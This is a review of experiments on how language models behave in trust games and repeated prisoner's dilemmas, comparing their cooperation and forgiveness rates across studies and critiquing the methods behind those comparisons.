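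Bauer and colleagues propose that GPT-4 maximises what they call conditional welfare. In this model, which Charness and Rabin published in 2002, a player values a weighted average of the two payoffs. The partner's payoff has weight ρ when the player is ahead and a weight σ, no larger than ρ, when the player is behind. After the first player has cooperated, the second can cooperate for 30 each or defect for 50 against 5. Cooperation is at least as good if

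30 ≥ 50(1−ρ) + 5ρ, which gives ρ ≥ 4/9.

After a defection, the second player can defect for 10 each or cooperate for 5 against 50. Cooperation is at least as good if

5(1−σ) + 50σ ≥ 10, which gives σ ≥ 1/9.

A player who puts a weight of one ninth on the partner's payoff would therefore cooperate after a defection, because giving up 5 points gives the partner another 40. The word "conditional" refers to who is ahead, and the formula does not include past behaviour. On this reading, GPT-4 cooperates because it chooses the outcome with the larger total, not because it forgives the defector.

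The model fits 97% of GPT-4's runs, 84.5% of GPT-3.5's and 79% of the human participants, and Bauer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is more consistently rational than people. But they report in a footnote that the model also fits 72.5% of answers drawn at random. Some pair of weights can justify each of the four ways a second player can respond to the two possible moves, so only the first move and the estimates test the model. The much stricter hypothesis of self-interest alone fits only 2.5% of GPT-4's runs and 26% of people.

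### How far newer models differ

Trust varies widely among more recent models. In Affonso's study of 25 models, a trust index ranges from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. The index draws on three games: a single trust game, a trust game repeated for ten rounds, and a gift-exchange game in which an employer sets a wage and a worker then chooses how much effort to make. Affonso describes the index as a normalised measure of trusting behaviour from 0 to 1 but gives no formula. A score of 0.66 does not necessarily mean that the model sent 66% of its money, so the index is only roughly comparable with the human average transfer of 50%. The two models also faced different partners. Claude Opus 4.5 played only scripted opponents, once each, while GPT-5 Nano also played other models and repeated each pairing five times.

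GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games either (1.5% of the time), while Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time. But a model that hands money to a stranger may still defect when both players move at once. Llama 3.3 70B had a trust index of 0.59, above the average of 0.57 for Anthropic's six models, but cooperated only 20% of the time.

Averages can also hide how a model plays. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, published in 2025, used 36 versions of the investment prompt and found that senders mostly passed on nothing, everything or a simple fraction. A model that sends everything half the time and nothing otherwise has the same average as one that always sends half.

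### Expecting a return and acting on it

Trust may depend on how much repayment a model expects. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured this expectation directly in 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. They showed each model five past exchanges and asked what share the next receiver would return. They then used the answer to generate five new exchanges, with some randomness, and asked the model to predict again. After up to 30 repetitions, the influence of the starting examples had faded, leaving the share that the model tends to assume when it has little evidence.

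GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to what human receivers return. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns. Llama 3.1 70B's answers clustered around two values, so their average matches neither. The prompt told the models to imagine they were behavioural economists, and GPT-4.1 may have reproduced a well-known finding from its training text.

These are predictions about somebody else, so they measure what a sender might expect rather than how trustworthy the model is. Yan and colleagues argue that they reveal both. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 one past exchange, had it play the receiver, and predicted its returns by combining that exchange with the model's assumed share. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with its actual returns, but the correlation was still 0.79 when they treated every possible share as equally likely instead of using the assumed one. Most of the predictive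 power therefore seems to come from the exchange GPT-4.1 had just seen.

GPT-4.1's predictions also depended on how the prompt described the sender. It predicted a return of 18%, or about $5.50 on a transfer of $10, for a sender described as neither warm nor competent. The predicted amount rose to about $6 for a sender described as only competent, $10.35 for one described as only warm, and about $13.40 for one described as both. By these predictions, only senders described as warm would get back more than they sent.

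A higher expected return does not always lead to a larger transfer, though. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented articles about people who use AI chatbots. The copies they call prosocial were trained on articles about users who mostly wanted to help others, and the copies they call antisocial on articles about users who mostly wanted to exploit others. Each copy then played the sender with $10, sometimes after reading a record of ten exchanges between the receiver and earlier partners. In another variant, a random device with the same record decided the return, but the receiver still kept the rest of the money.

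| Past returns | Who decides the return | Prosocial copies send | Antisocial copies send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | A person | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| Generous | A user of AI chatbots | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Generous | A random device | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Very low | A person | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| Very low | A random device | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial copies sent almost nothing to a person who had repaid others badly, but sent most of their money when a device with the same record made the decision. A sender interested only in profit would have sent little in either case, so their distrust was directed at people rather than at the risk of losing money. The second row is the clearest sign that similar expectations can lead to different choices. The two kinds of copies predicted almost the same return from a chatbot user with a generous record ($14.9 and $15.2 on a transfer of $10), yet one kind sent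 more than twice as much as the other.

More evidence did not always lead to a more sensible decision. Both kinds of copies sent a person nothing after three exchanges with very low returns, but the prosocial copies sent $4.3 after ten such exchanges. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, another open model, and some details differed. The prosocial copies of OLMo also sent more than the antisocial ones when a device with a poor record decided the return. When there was no record, the antisocial copies predicted a slightly larger return than the prosocial ones ($13.2 against $12.6) but sent an unfamiliar person less ($1.1 against $3.4).

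## Why did early studies find both unforgiving and over-forgiving models?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers reached opposite conclusions about how language models respond to a defection. One team found that GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once. Another found that two other models kept cooperating with partners that defected in a fifth of all rounds. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, but later papers still cite these experiments. Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set up the games.

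### A partner that defects once

Akata and colleagues told each model that the game would last ten rounds. Each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator nothing. The five models played one another, and each also played three scripted opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected only in round 1. The researchers added this last opponent to see whether a model would start cooperating with it again.

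The table shows how often each model defected. For comparison, its last three rows show what three well-known strategies would do.

| Share of rounds with a defection | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects once | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude 2 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| text-davinci-003 | 90% | 10% | 40% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
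| *Grim trigger* | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| *Tit-for-tat* | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| *Win-stay, lose-shift* | 0% | 90% | 50% |

GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and then defected in all nine remaining rounds against the partner that had defected once. Only grim trigger matches GPT-4's play against all three opponents. Win-stay, lose-shift would also have defected from round 2 onwards against the one-time defector, since it switches to defection after earning nothing and keeps defecting while defection earns 10 points. But it would have alternated between cooperation and defection against the permanent defector. GPT-4 did not follow grim trigger perfectly. In its game with Claude 2, it defected seven times and scored 43 points, so it must have cooperated at least once after Claude 2 had defected.

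In the same experiment, Llama 2 70B and text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, went to the other extreme and cooperated in every round, even with the permanent defector. This may not have been forgiveness, because both models also gave the same answer in every round of a separate coordination game. Akata and colleagues excluded several smaller models for choosing the first option in the prompt more than 95% of the time, whatever it was. A model with this bias would look like an unconditional cooperator in any game that listed cooperation first.

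The other two models are also hard to classify. Claude 2 defected against every partner, so its defections after one partner's lapse were hardly a response to that lapse. Text-davinci-003 defected only once against the partner that defected once, but nine times against the partner that never defected. The models were run at temperature 0, and each figure appears to come from a single game, so a difference of one or two rounds means little.

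The researchers checked whether the wording of the prompt explained GPT-4's refusal to resume cooperation. They varied the letters, their order and the unit of payment, and also tried two cover stories, explicit goals, longer games and payoffs described in words. They concluded that the wording was not responsible. In all but two combinations of letters and units, both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds. Both exceptions used coins instead of points or dollars.

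### Punishment or exploitation?

GPT-4's nine defections look like lasting punishment, but they were also profitable. The partner cooperated from round 2 onwards whatever GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 earned 10 points a round by defecting instead of the 8 it would have earned by cooperating. It finished with 90 points, but would have had 74 if it had retaliated once and returned to cooperation in round 3. Backward induction from the announced ending gave it another reason to defect. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that constant defection can be the best policy in this game.

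Two of GPT-4's other games are evidence against pure exploitation. It cooperated for all ten rounds with the partner that always cooperated and with a copy of itself, although defecting in round 10 would have earned it 2 more points in each game. The partner's defection therefore seems to have triggered the change in GPT-4's play. It is less clear why the change lasted. By round 3, the record in the prompt showed that the partner had cooperated in the round after its own defection and had gained nothing by cooperating. By round 4, it also showed that the partner did not retaliate. A player seeking only profit would have had good reason to keep defecting.

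The researchers also considered whether GPT-4 had failed to recognise that its partner wanted to cooperate again. They told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points possible. This suggests it would exploit a partner whose cooperation was certain, so exploitation could also account for some of its defections in the original game.

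In another variation, based on Fudenberg and colleagues' noisy games, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player can sometimes make mistakes. The partner's moves, the payoffs and the announced ending stayed the same, but GPT-4 resumed cooperation in round 3. If it had been defecting only for profit, the warning should have made no difference, since a partner that errs occasionally and otherwise cooperates is just as easy to exploit. GPT-4's play evidently depended on whether the prompt included an innocent explanation for the partner's defection.

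Even with the warning, GPT-4 retaliated in round 2. Its forgiveness rate q, which counts only the move right after a defection, was therefore 0 with or without the warning. The warning changed what GPT-4 did after the partner cooperated again. It returned to cooperation, as tit-for-tat would have done. People in the noisy games were more forgiving and often overlooked the first defection. The warning may also have worked as a hint that forgiving mistakes was the expected answer.

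### Did the researchers vary the chance of another round?

In the discussion section of the 2025 journal version, Akata and colleagues write that GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round or when they varied the probability that the game would continue. They suggest that it may be unable to reason backwards from the end of a game. Its response to a defection might still be different in a game with no known last round.

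The article doesn't report which continuation probabilities the researchers used, how many of these games they ran or how often GPT-4 cooperated in them. Its methods section describes only ten-round games with δ = 1, which in a game of fixed length means that points from later rounds count in full, not that the game is certain to continue. The researchers list their focus on games of known length as a limitation and call for work on games with uncertain endings. Their remark about continuation probabilities is therefore weak evidence, and the ten-round results apply only to games with an announced ending.

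### Partners that defect at random

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, argued that ten rounds may be too few for a model to detect a partner's pattern. They used games of 100 rounds and stated this number in the prompt. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt called the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". Before analysing any games, they quizzed the models about the rules and the record of play, for example by asking for the lowest possible payoff or the move in a particular round. The models answered most types of question with 80% to 100% accuracy.

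The partner cooperated in each round with a fixed probability α, whatever the model had done. The researchers varied α from 0 to 1 and ran 100 games at each value. They also used the Strategy Frequency Estimation Method to find which familiar strategy best matched each model's moves.

| Model | How cooperation changed with α | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Close to 0% up to α = 0.4, then a steep rise around 0.6 to 0.7 | Grim trigger up to α = 0.6, unconditional cooperation above |
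| Llama 3 70B | Below 30% for every α under 1, nearly 100% at α = 1 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% to 40% for α under 0.5, then a gradual rise that stopped short of 100% | Grim trigger up to α = 0.6, unconditional cooperation above |

Llama 2 turned to defection when the partner defected in more than about 30% to 40% of rounds. GPT-3.5 had no sharp threshold, and Llama 3 turned to defection even when the partner rarely defected. Grim trigger explains Llama 3's behavior better than exploitation does, although Fontana and colleagues call the model exploitative. Llama 3 cooperated almost fully with the partner that never defected, which was the most profitable one to exploit. At α = 0.9, the partner's first defection comes in round 10 on average, so a grim-trigger player would cooperate in only about 10 of the 100 rounds. Llama 3 therefore resembled GPT-4, even though the two experiments had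 very different designs.

The researchers also gave each model a forgiveness score. It rises with the number of defections the model forgives and falls with the number of times the model keeps defecting after a partner who defected has returned to cooperation. Unlike q, the score therefore reflects whether a model returns to cooperation later. Llama 3's score stayed low for every α below 1. The scores of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were low when the partner defected often and higher once α exceeded 0.5. Tit-for-tat never defects first, retaliates promptly and forgives. All three models usually avoided defecting first, but none of them also showed both of the other traits at any value of α.

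The penalties are hard to interpret because the partner played at random. Fontana and colleagues treat its cooperation after a defection as a request for forgiveness, but it happened by chance. Because the model could not influence the partner, defection also earned more at every α. At α = 0.8, cooperating earns an average of 2.4 points a round (0.8 × 3), and defecting earns 4.2 (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1). A partner able to adapt could have exploited such tolerance. If it defected in 20% of rounds against an unconditional cooperator, it would earn 3.4 points a round instead of 3, and it would soon learn to defect more. In this sense Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were too forgiving towards mostly cooperative partners, but the experiment included no partner that could exploit them.

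"Unconditional cooperation" is also a questionable label for Llama 2, which defected steadily against hostile partners. The researchers' list of strategies had none that punish only after two or three defections, as most people did in Fudenberg and colleagues' noisy games. The title's comparison with humans is limited too, because it relies on earlier experiments in which people mostly played other people in games with random endings. Nobody tested people against the random partners that the models faced.

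### How much of the record the model can see

Fontana and colleagues included only the last ten rounds in the prompt, so any defection disappeared from it ten rounds later. They chose this limit after testing Llama 2 against a partner that always defected. With the full history in the prompt, Llama 2 shifted to defection after about five to ten rounds. It then began to cooperate again, and from about round 50 it cooperated fully, although its partner had never cooperated. With only ten rounds in the prompt, it kept defecting until the end. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 preferred positive words and had difficulty extracting useful information from long prompts.

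They preferred the ten-round limit because they considered steady defection the only logical response to such a partner. This is a sensible check that a model is following the game, but it means they chose the setting partly by the behaviour it produced. With the full history, Llama 2 would have looked far more forgiving. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played much the same either way.

Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the partner seldom defected, but Llama 3 was not. Some later summaries omit this difference. *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas*, for instance, cites the experiment as evidence that earlier models were especially forgiving.

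### A partner that returns defections

A tit-for-tat partner provides a better test, since a player who keeps defecting against it loses points. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, had GPT-3.5 play a game with an announced length of six rounds against four scripted opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit-for-tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 0, and the prompt described the moves as a choice between two investment projects.

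Suppose the player cooperates in round 1 and the tit-for-tat partner opens with a defection. If the player overlooks it and always cooperates, it earns nothing in round 1 and 5 points in each later round, for a total of 25. If the player also uses tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting and the player earns 21. A grim-trigger player earns 19. Forgiving the defection therefore earns more than retaliating, unlike in the experiment with GPT-4.

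Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish personas, and gave a control group neutral instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant." In all three versions of the model they tested, from March, June and November 2023, the cooperative and control groups cooperated about as often with a tit-for-tat partner that opened with a defection as with a partner that always defected. For the June version, their statistical estimates imply that a typical control player cooperated in about 40% of rounds with either of these partners, but in nearly 70% with a tit-for-tat partner that opened with cooperation.

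A single opening defection thus lowered cooperation considerably, even though the partner would have cooperated as soon as GPT-3.5 did. The researchers had expected the cooperative personas to distinguish this partner from a permanent defector. They interpret the result as unexpected forgiveness towards the permanent defector, but it could equally be a failure to rebuild cooperation with a partner that was ready for it. Their measure, the share of all rounds in which the model cooperated, can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't show when the model retaliated or returned to cooperation. It does make grim trigger unlikely as a general description, since a grim-trigger player would have cooperated in only one of six rounds (17%) with either partner.

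The personas also strongly affected how often the model cooperated. In the November version, altruistic personas cooperated in at least 75% of rounds whatever their partner did. In the March and November versions, competitive personas cooperated in fewer than 40% of rounds, and their partner's behaviour had no detectable effect. A one-sentence persona at the start of the prompt could therefore make the same model look far too forgiving or generally uncooperative.

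### Which differences could explain the disagreement?

| | Akata and colleagues | Fontana and colleagues | Phelps and Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B, text-davinci-002 and -003 | Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, mostly with personas |
| Rounds | 10 | 100 | 6 |
| Last round known? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | 10, 8, 5, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 7, 5, 3, 0 |
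| Names of the moves | Neutral letters | "Cooperate" and "Defect" | Projects with neutral labels |
| Opponent | Defects once, always or never | Cooperates at random with probability α | Always cooperates, always defects, or plays tit-for-tat |
| Measure of forgiveness | Whether cooperation resumes after one defection | Score based on forgiven defections and penalties | Share of rounds with cooperation, compared across partners |

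All three teams told the models which round would be last, so this can't explain why their results differ. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Llama 2 and Llama 3 played very differently under the same conditions, so the early studies gave no single answer about how language models treat a defector.

But the design of the experiments mattered too. Llama 2 70B never defected against a permanent defector in Akata and colleagues' ten-round games, yet it shifted to steady defection within five to ten rounds in Fontana and colleagues' games. The neutral letters in Akata and colleagues' prompt may have led it to repeat one answer, whereas Fontana and colleagues used a longer prompt that stated the goal of earning as many points as possible and that they had validated with a comprehension test. Randomness in the replies is a less likely explanation, because the overall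 relation between α and cooperation hardly changed when Fontana and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5.

The payoffs may have contributed as well. A player that forgives a partner earns S instead of P if the partner defects again. That is a loss of 5 points in the game that GPT-4 played, 3 in Phelps and Russell's and only 1 in Fontana and colleagues'. A model that took this risk into account would be slower to forgive in GPT-4's game, but none of the three teams varied the payoffs to test this.

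The timing of the defection may matter just as much. GPT-4's partner defected in round 1, before the two had ever cooperated. A random partner with a high α usually cooperates for several rounds before defecting, which makes the defection easier to treat as an exception. GPT-4's refusal to cooperate after a first-round defection is therefore not directly comparable with Fudenberg and colleagues' figures for people, whose partners had cooperated until they defected. We also can't tell from it how GPT-4 would have treated a defection by a partner that had cooperated for a long time.

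## How do models of 2025 and 2026 answer a defection?

Recent models that cooperate readily also tend to stop as soon as their partner defects. The broadest evidence comes from Affonso, who tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten are cooperation games, in which a player's own gain conflicts with the common good. These include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, in which players choose how much to pay into a shared fund. The other three involve harvesting a common resource, splitting a restaurant bill and deciding whether to visit a crowded bar. The prompt gave the number of rounds, usually ten, listed all earlier moves and labelled the options with neutral letters.

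Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves and scripted opponents, with five repetitions of each pairing. The other nine were frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, and played only scripted opponents, once per pairing in each game. The 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma included tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a permanent defector and a player that chose at random.

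Affonso then checked what the partner had done in the previous round, for every round after the first. The table shows the resulting rates for nine models. The number of cooperative moves follows from q and the number of rounds, so it is approximate for models with many rounds.

| Model | p | q | Rounds after a defection | Cooperative moves in them | Affonso's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 179 | 8 | Strict reciprocator |
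| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 1,875 | 6 | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 181 | 5 | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 195 | 3 | Strict reciprocator |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 2,370 | 121 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 1,726 | 316 | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 248 | 12 | Strict reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 1,957 | 434 | Anti-reciprocator |
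| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2,359 | 24 | Unconditional defector |

None of the 25 models cooperates unconditionally, and none forgives more than a third of defections, which is the highest safe rate under the usual payoffs. The most forgiving model, Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, forgives 24% of them. It returns cooperation less than half the time.

People seem to forgive more often than the models do, since Fudenberg and colleagues report forgiveness rates of 13% to 42% in games without noise. But those rates cover only the first defection after unbroken cooperation, while Affonso counts every defection, including the ninth in a row.

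### Do the rates support the types?

In the main text, Affonso sorts the models into four types. Strict reciprocators usually return cooperation and seldom forgive. Grudge-holders also return cooperation but forgive almost nothing, which Affonso likens to grim trigger. Unconditional defectors hardly respond to their partner at all. The only anti-reciprocator, Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. The supplement adds moderate and weak reciprocators for the models in between.

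In the supplement, a grudge-holder is a model with p above 60% and q below 3%. GPT-4.1 meets both criteria and forgives less often than Gemini 3 Pro, but Affonso calls GPT-4.1 a strict reciprocator. The data are barely enough to distinguish these models, since GPT-4.1 forgave three times, Gemini 3 Pro five times and Opus 4.6 eight times. If every round counts as an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval for q is about 1% to 6% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 2% to 9% for Opus 4.6. Only Gemini 3 Flash, with nearly 1,900 rounds, is clearly less forgiving than the Claude models.

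Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both have a q of zero, so a q of zero alone wouldn't show that a model holds grudges. Grim trigger has a lower p, because it keeps defecting after the partner has returned to cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash has a p of 83.6%, but Affonso reports that the Gemini 3 models always defect in the announced last round, and about one in nine of the rounds counted here is a last round. Without those rounds, its p would be about 94%, so Gemini 3 Flash may be playing tit-for-tat with a defection at the end. Checking this would require counting its moves after a partner has defected and then cooperated again, which Affonso doesn't report separately. Buscemi, Le, Han and colleagues (2026) train classifiers to recognise well-known strategies in a model's play instead of relying on counts of cooperative moves.

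The rates also pool all opponents, including some that a model should not forgive. If Opus 4.6 met the permanent defector once in each of the four prisoner's dilemmas, these games supplied 36 of its 179 rounds after a defection, and leaving them out would raise its q to 5.6% at most. But other scripts did not reward forgiveness either, so a low q against them is also good play. One chose at random, and two did the opposite of the model's last move, so they answered cooperation with defection.

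Pooling the games also causes problems. In the crowded-bar game, it isn't obvious which choice counts as cooperation. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 7 points and the cooperator earns none, while two cooperators earn 3 each. Two players who take turns defecting average 3.5 points each per round, which is more than they would earn by always cooperating.

The paper's trial counts do not add up. Affonso describes 54,560 trials for the 16 cheaper models and about 3,300 for the frontier models, but gives a total of 51,906. The supplement's list of models sums to this total, with 47,969 trials for the first group and 3,937 for the second. The discrepancy probably doesn't affect p and q, because for every model in the table above, the number of rounds used to calculate the two rates is exactly nine times its number of cooperation games, as expected for ten-round games.

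### From one generation to the next

Affonso concludes that cooperation depends mainly on the developer and shifts unpredictably between generations. He reports that cooperation among OpenAI models fell 33-fold, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. But Nano models are smaller than Mini models, so the drop may reflect size as well as generation. The next table compares models within the same product line.

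| Product line | Cooperation | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-4.1 Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 50% → 39% → 6% | 67% → 63% → 11% | 18% → 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.3 → GPT-5.4 | 54% → 23% → 48% | 72% → 34% → 65% | 2% → 2% → 5% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 → 2.5 → 3 | 8% → 29% → 57% | 13% → 54% → 84% | 6% → 11% → 0.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3 → 3.1 | 56% → 36% | 78% → 63% | 3% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 69% → 71% | 89% → 92% | 9% → 4% |
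| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 70% → 72% | 90% → 93% | 4% → 5% |

The Mini models became much less cooperative, but the drop was eightfold rather than 33-fold, and cooperation recovered in the larger OpenAI models. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, though Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than its predecessor. The overall cooperation rate is a poor guide to forgiveness. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated seven times as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash but forgave far fewer defections.

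Differences between a developer's cheap and expensive models are harder to interpret because the two groups faced different partners. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40% of the time and Opus 4.6 72%, and Affonso suggests that more capable Claude models are more cooperative. But Haiku was responding to a defection in half of the counted rounds, compared with only 28% for Opus. If Haiku had kept its own p and q but faced Opus's mix of partners, it would have cooperated in 51% of the rounds after the first instead of 37%. Opus cooperated in 68% of those rounds, so nearly half of the gap may come from the partners.

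### What low forgiveness would do in a long game

A rate of 4.5% sounds close to zero, but over many rounds it has very different consequences from 0.3%. Suppose two identical players cooperate in a share x of cases in some round. In the next round, each cooperates with probability p if the partner has just cooperated and with probability q if not, so the new share is px + q(1−x). It stops changing when

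x = px + q(1−x), which gives x = q/(1−p+q).

With Opus 4.6's rates this is 0.045/(0.072 + 0.045), or about 38%. With Gemini 3 Flash's rates it is about 2%, and with GPT-4.1's about 5%. Opus 4.6's figure is low even though it repays 92.8% of cooperative moves, because each failure to repay the other 7.2% starts a spell of defection. Since it forgives only 4.5% of defections, a spell lasts about 22 moves on average.

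If Opus 4.6 forgave a third of all defections, its long-run cooperation rate would rise from 38% to 82%. The rate would rise just as far if q stayed at 4.5% and p went up to 99%, because there would be fewer defections to forgive. GPT-4o Mini would settle at 36%, close to Opus 4.6's 38%, because it repays cooperation much less reliably but forgives 18% of defections.

These figures are only an illustration, because the formula treats p and q as fixed traits, while the measured rates pool many partners and several kinds of game. The games were also too short to reach the long-run level. If two players with Opus 4.6's rates began by cooperating, they would still cooperate in 59% of cases in round 10.

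### Asking about one specified outcome

Forgiveness is easier to isolate if the researcher sets the outcome of the previous round. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) did this with a prompt that describes an interaction of "several rounds" with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They labelled the moves L and R, stated what both players chose in the previous round, and asked for the next move as a single letter. They sent each model this prompt 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes, and another version 50 times for the opening round.

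| Share of answers that cooperate | Opening round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | about 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

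Here every model faces the same situations equally often, so the results don't depend on which partners it would otherwise have had. The prompt also separates two situations that q combines. In one, the partner defected while the model cooperated. In the other, both defected. Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated after the first and always cooperated after the second, so its q could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how often each situation arose.

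GPT-4o answers exactly as grim trigger would. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers resemble win-stay, lose-shift, and Llama's resemble generous tit-for-tat. Pal and colleagues identify Claude Sonnet 4's strategy as Forgiver, which punishes exploitation once and cooperates after every other outcome. GPT-5 falls between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift.

Only Llama ever cooperated right after being exploited, but cooperation can recover without this kind of forgiveness. Suppose two copies of GPT-5 are cooperating when one defects by accident. In the next round, the victim retaliates. With probability 46%, the offender defects again in that round, and both then return to cooperation. Otherwise the offender cooperates and is exploited, and the process repeats with the roles reversed. If the copies kept to the rates in the table, they would be cooperating again about three rounds after the accident on average.

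By the same calculation, two copies of Llama would take about four rounds to recover, and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro nine or ten. Two copies of GPT-4o would never recover. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would take turns defecting, like tit-for-tat players, because each retaliates just as the other returns to cooperation. This would continue until another accident broke the pattern. The name Forgiver comes from research on games in which the players move alternately, and the strategy is less forgiving than its name suggests when both move at once.

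Pal and colleagues also ran 15 tournaments between the models' strategies, each based on answers to a different version of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4's strategy won 12 of them. But nearly all the strategies started by cooperating and returned cooperation, so the results are weak evidence of how well they recover from accidental defections.

### Why the same model can look so different

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. It cooperated after 14% of its partners' cooperative moves in Affonso's games and after 98% to 100% in Pal and colleagues' experiment. The anti-reciprocal type, whose only member is Llama, may therefore reflect the experiment more than the model.

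The letters are one possible cause. According to Affonso's supplement, the letter for cooperation could change from one round to the next. A model that repeated a letter from the record, rather than the move it stood for, would then respond to its partner in ways that make no strategic sense. Pal and colleagues' prompt, by contrast, always uses L for cooperation and lists it first, so a preference for the first option would look like cooperation. Such a preference can't explain the results for the other four models, which all chose R after being exploited, but it may have raised some of Llama's rates.

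The Claude models also differ between the studies. Against a permanent defector, Forgiver alternates between cooperation and defection, so over ten rounds it cooperates after four of the nine defections it can respond to. In four such games, it would forgive 16 times. Opus 4.6 forgave only eight times in its 72 cooperation games. Either the newer model plays differently from Claude Sonnet 4, or models respond more harshly when they see the complete record of a game than when they see only the previous round.

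Pal and colleagues tested the effect of a longer record by describing the last two rounds to the models. Claude Sonnet 4 became less forgiving, defecting even after a round of mutual cooperation if the partner had exploited it in the round before that. Llama became more forgiving and cooperated unless the partner had exploited it twice in a row. (One sentence in the paper also lists Llama among the models that always defect after being exploited, apparently a mistake for Gemini 2.5 Pro.) Llama's answers resemble those of the people in Fudenberg and colleagues' noisy games, who typically overlooked one defection but not two or three.

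A two-round record still can't reveal a grudge that lasts ten rounds, and the prompt attributes moves to the model that it never made. The 50 repetitions also provide less certainty than they seem to, because the researchers chose settings that make the replies nearly deterministic. Fifty identical answers to one prompt don't show how the model would answer a paraphrase. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) avoids the limits of a short record by having the model write a complete strategy in words, which the researchers turn into a Python program. The strategy covers every possible history, but the model may not follow it when choosing one move at a time.

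### The price of forgiving

The early studies left open whether models forgive less when forgiving loses them more points. Pal and colleagues varied this loss, x, between 0 and 10 points. Each player earned 10 points if both cooperated and x if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 + x and the cooperator earned nothing. A player who forgives and meets another defection therefore earns x points less than by defecting again.

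In this game, the highest safe forgiveness rate is 1 − x/10. With x = 1, a player could forgive nine defections out of ten without giving the partner a reason to defect. Yet four of the five models never forgave exploitation, even when x was small. The value of x mattered more after mutual defection. When x was small, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o played win-stay, lose-shift, so they tried to restore cooperation after both players had defected. When x was large, they switched to versions of grim trigger. GPT-5 moved from Forgiver towards constant defection as x rose. Claude Sonnet 4 kept playing Forgiver at every x below 10.

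These models thus adjust their willingness to make a fresh start, but almost always defect after being exploited. Adding a single sentence to the prompt can get them to cooperate even then. When told to "be a saint", four of the five cooperated whatever had happened, and Llama played Forgiver. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five always defect. Even "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defect almost always, though the original prompt had already stated that the reward was the total number of points.

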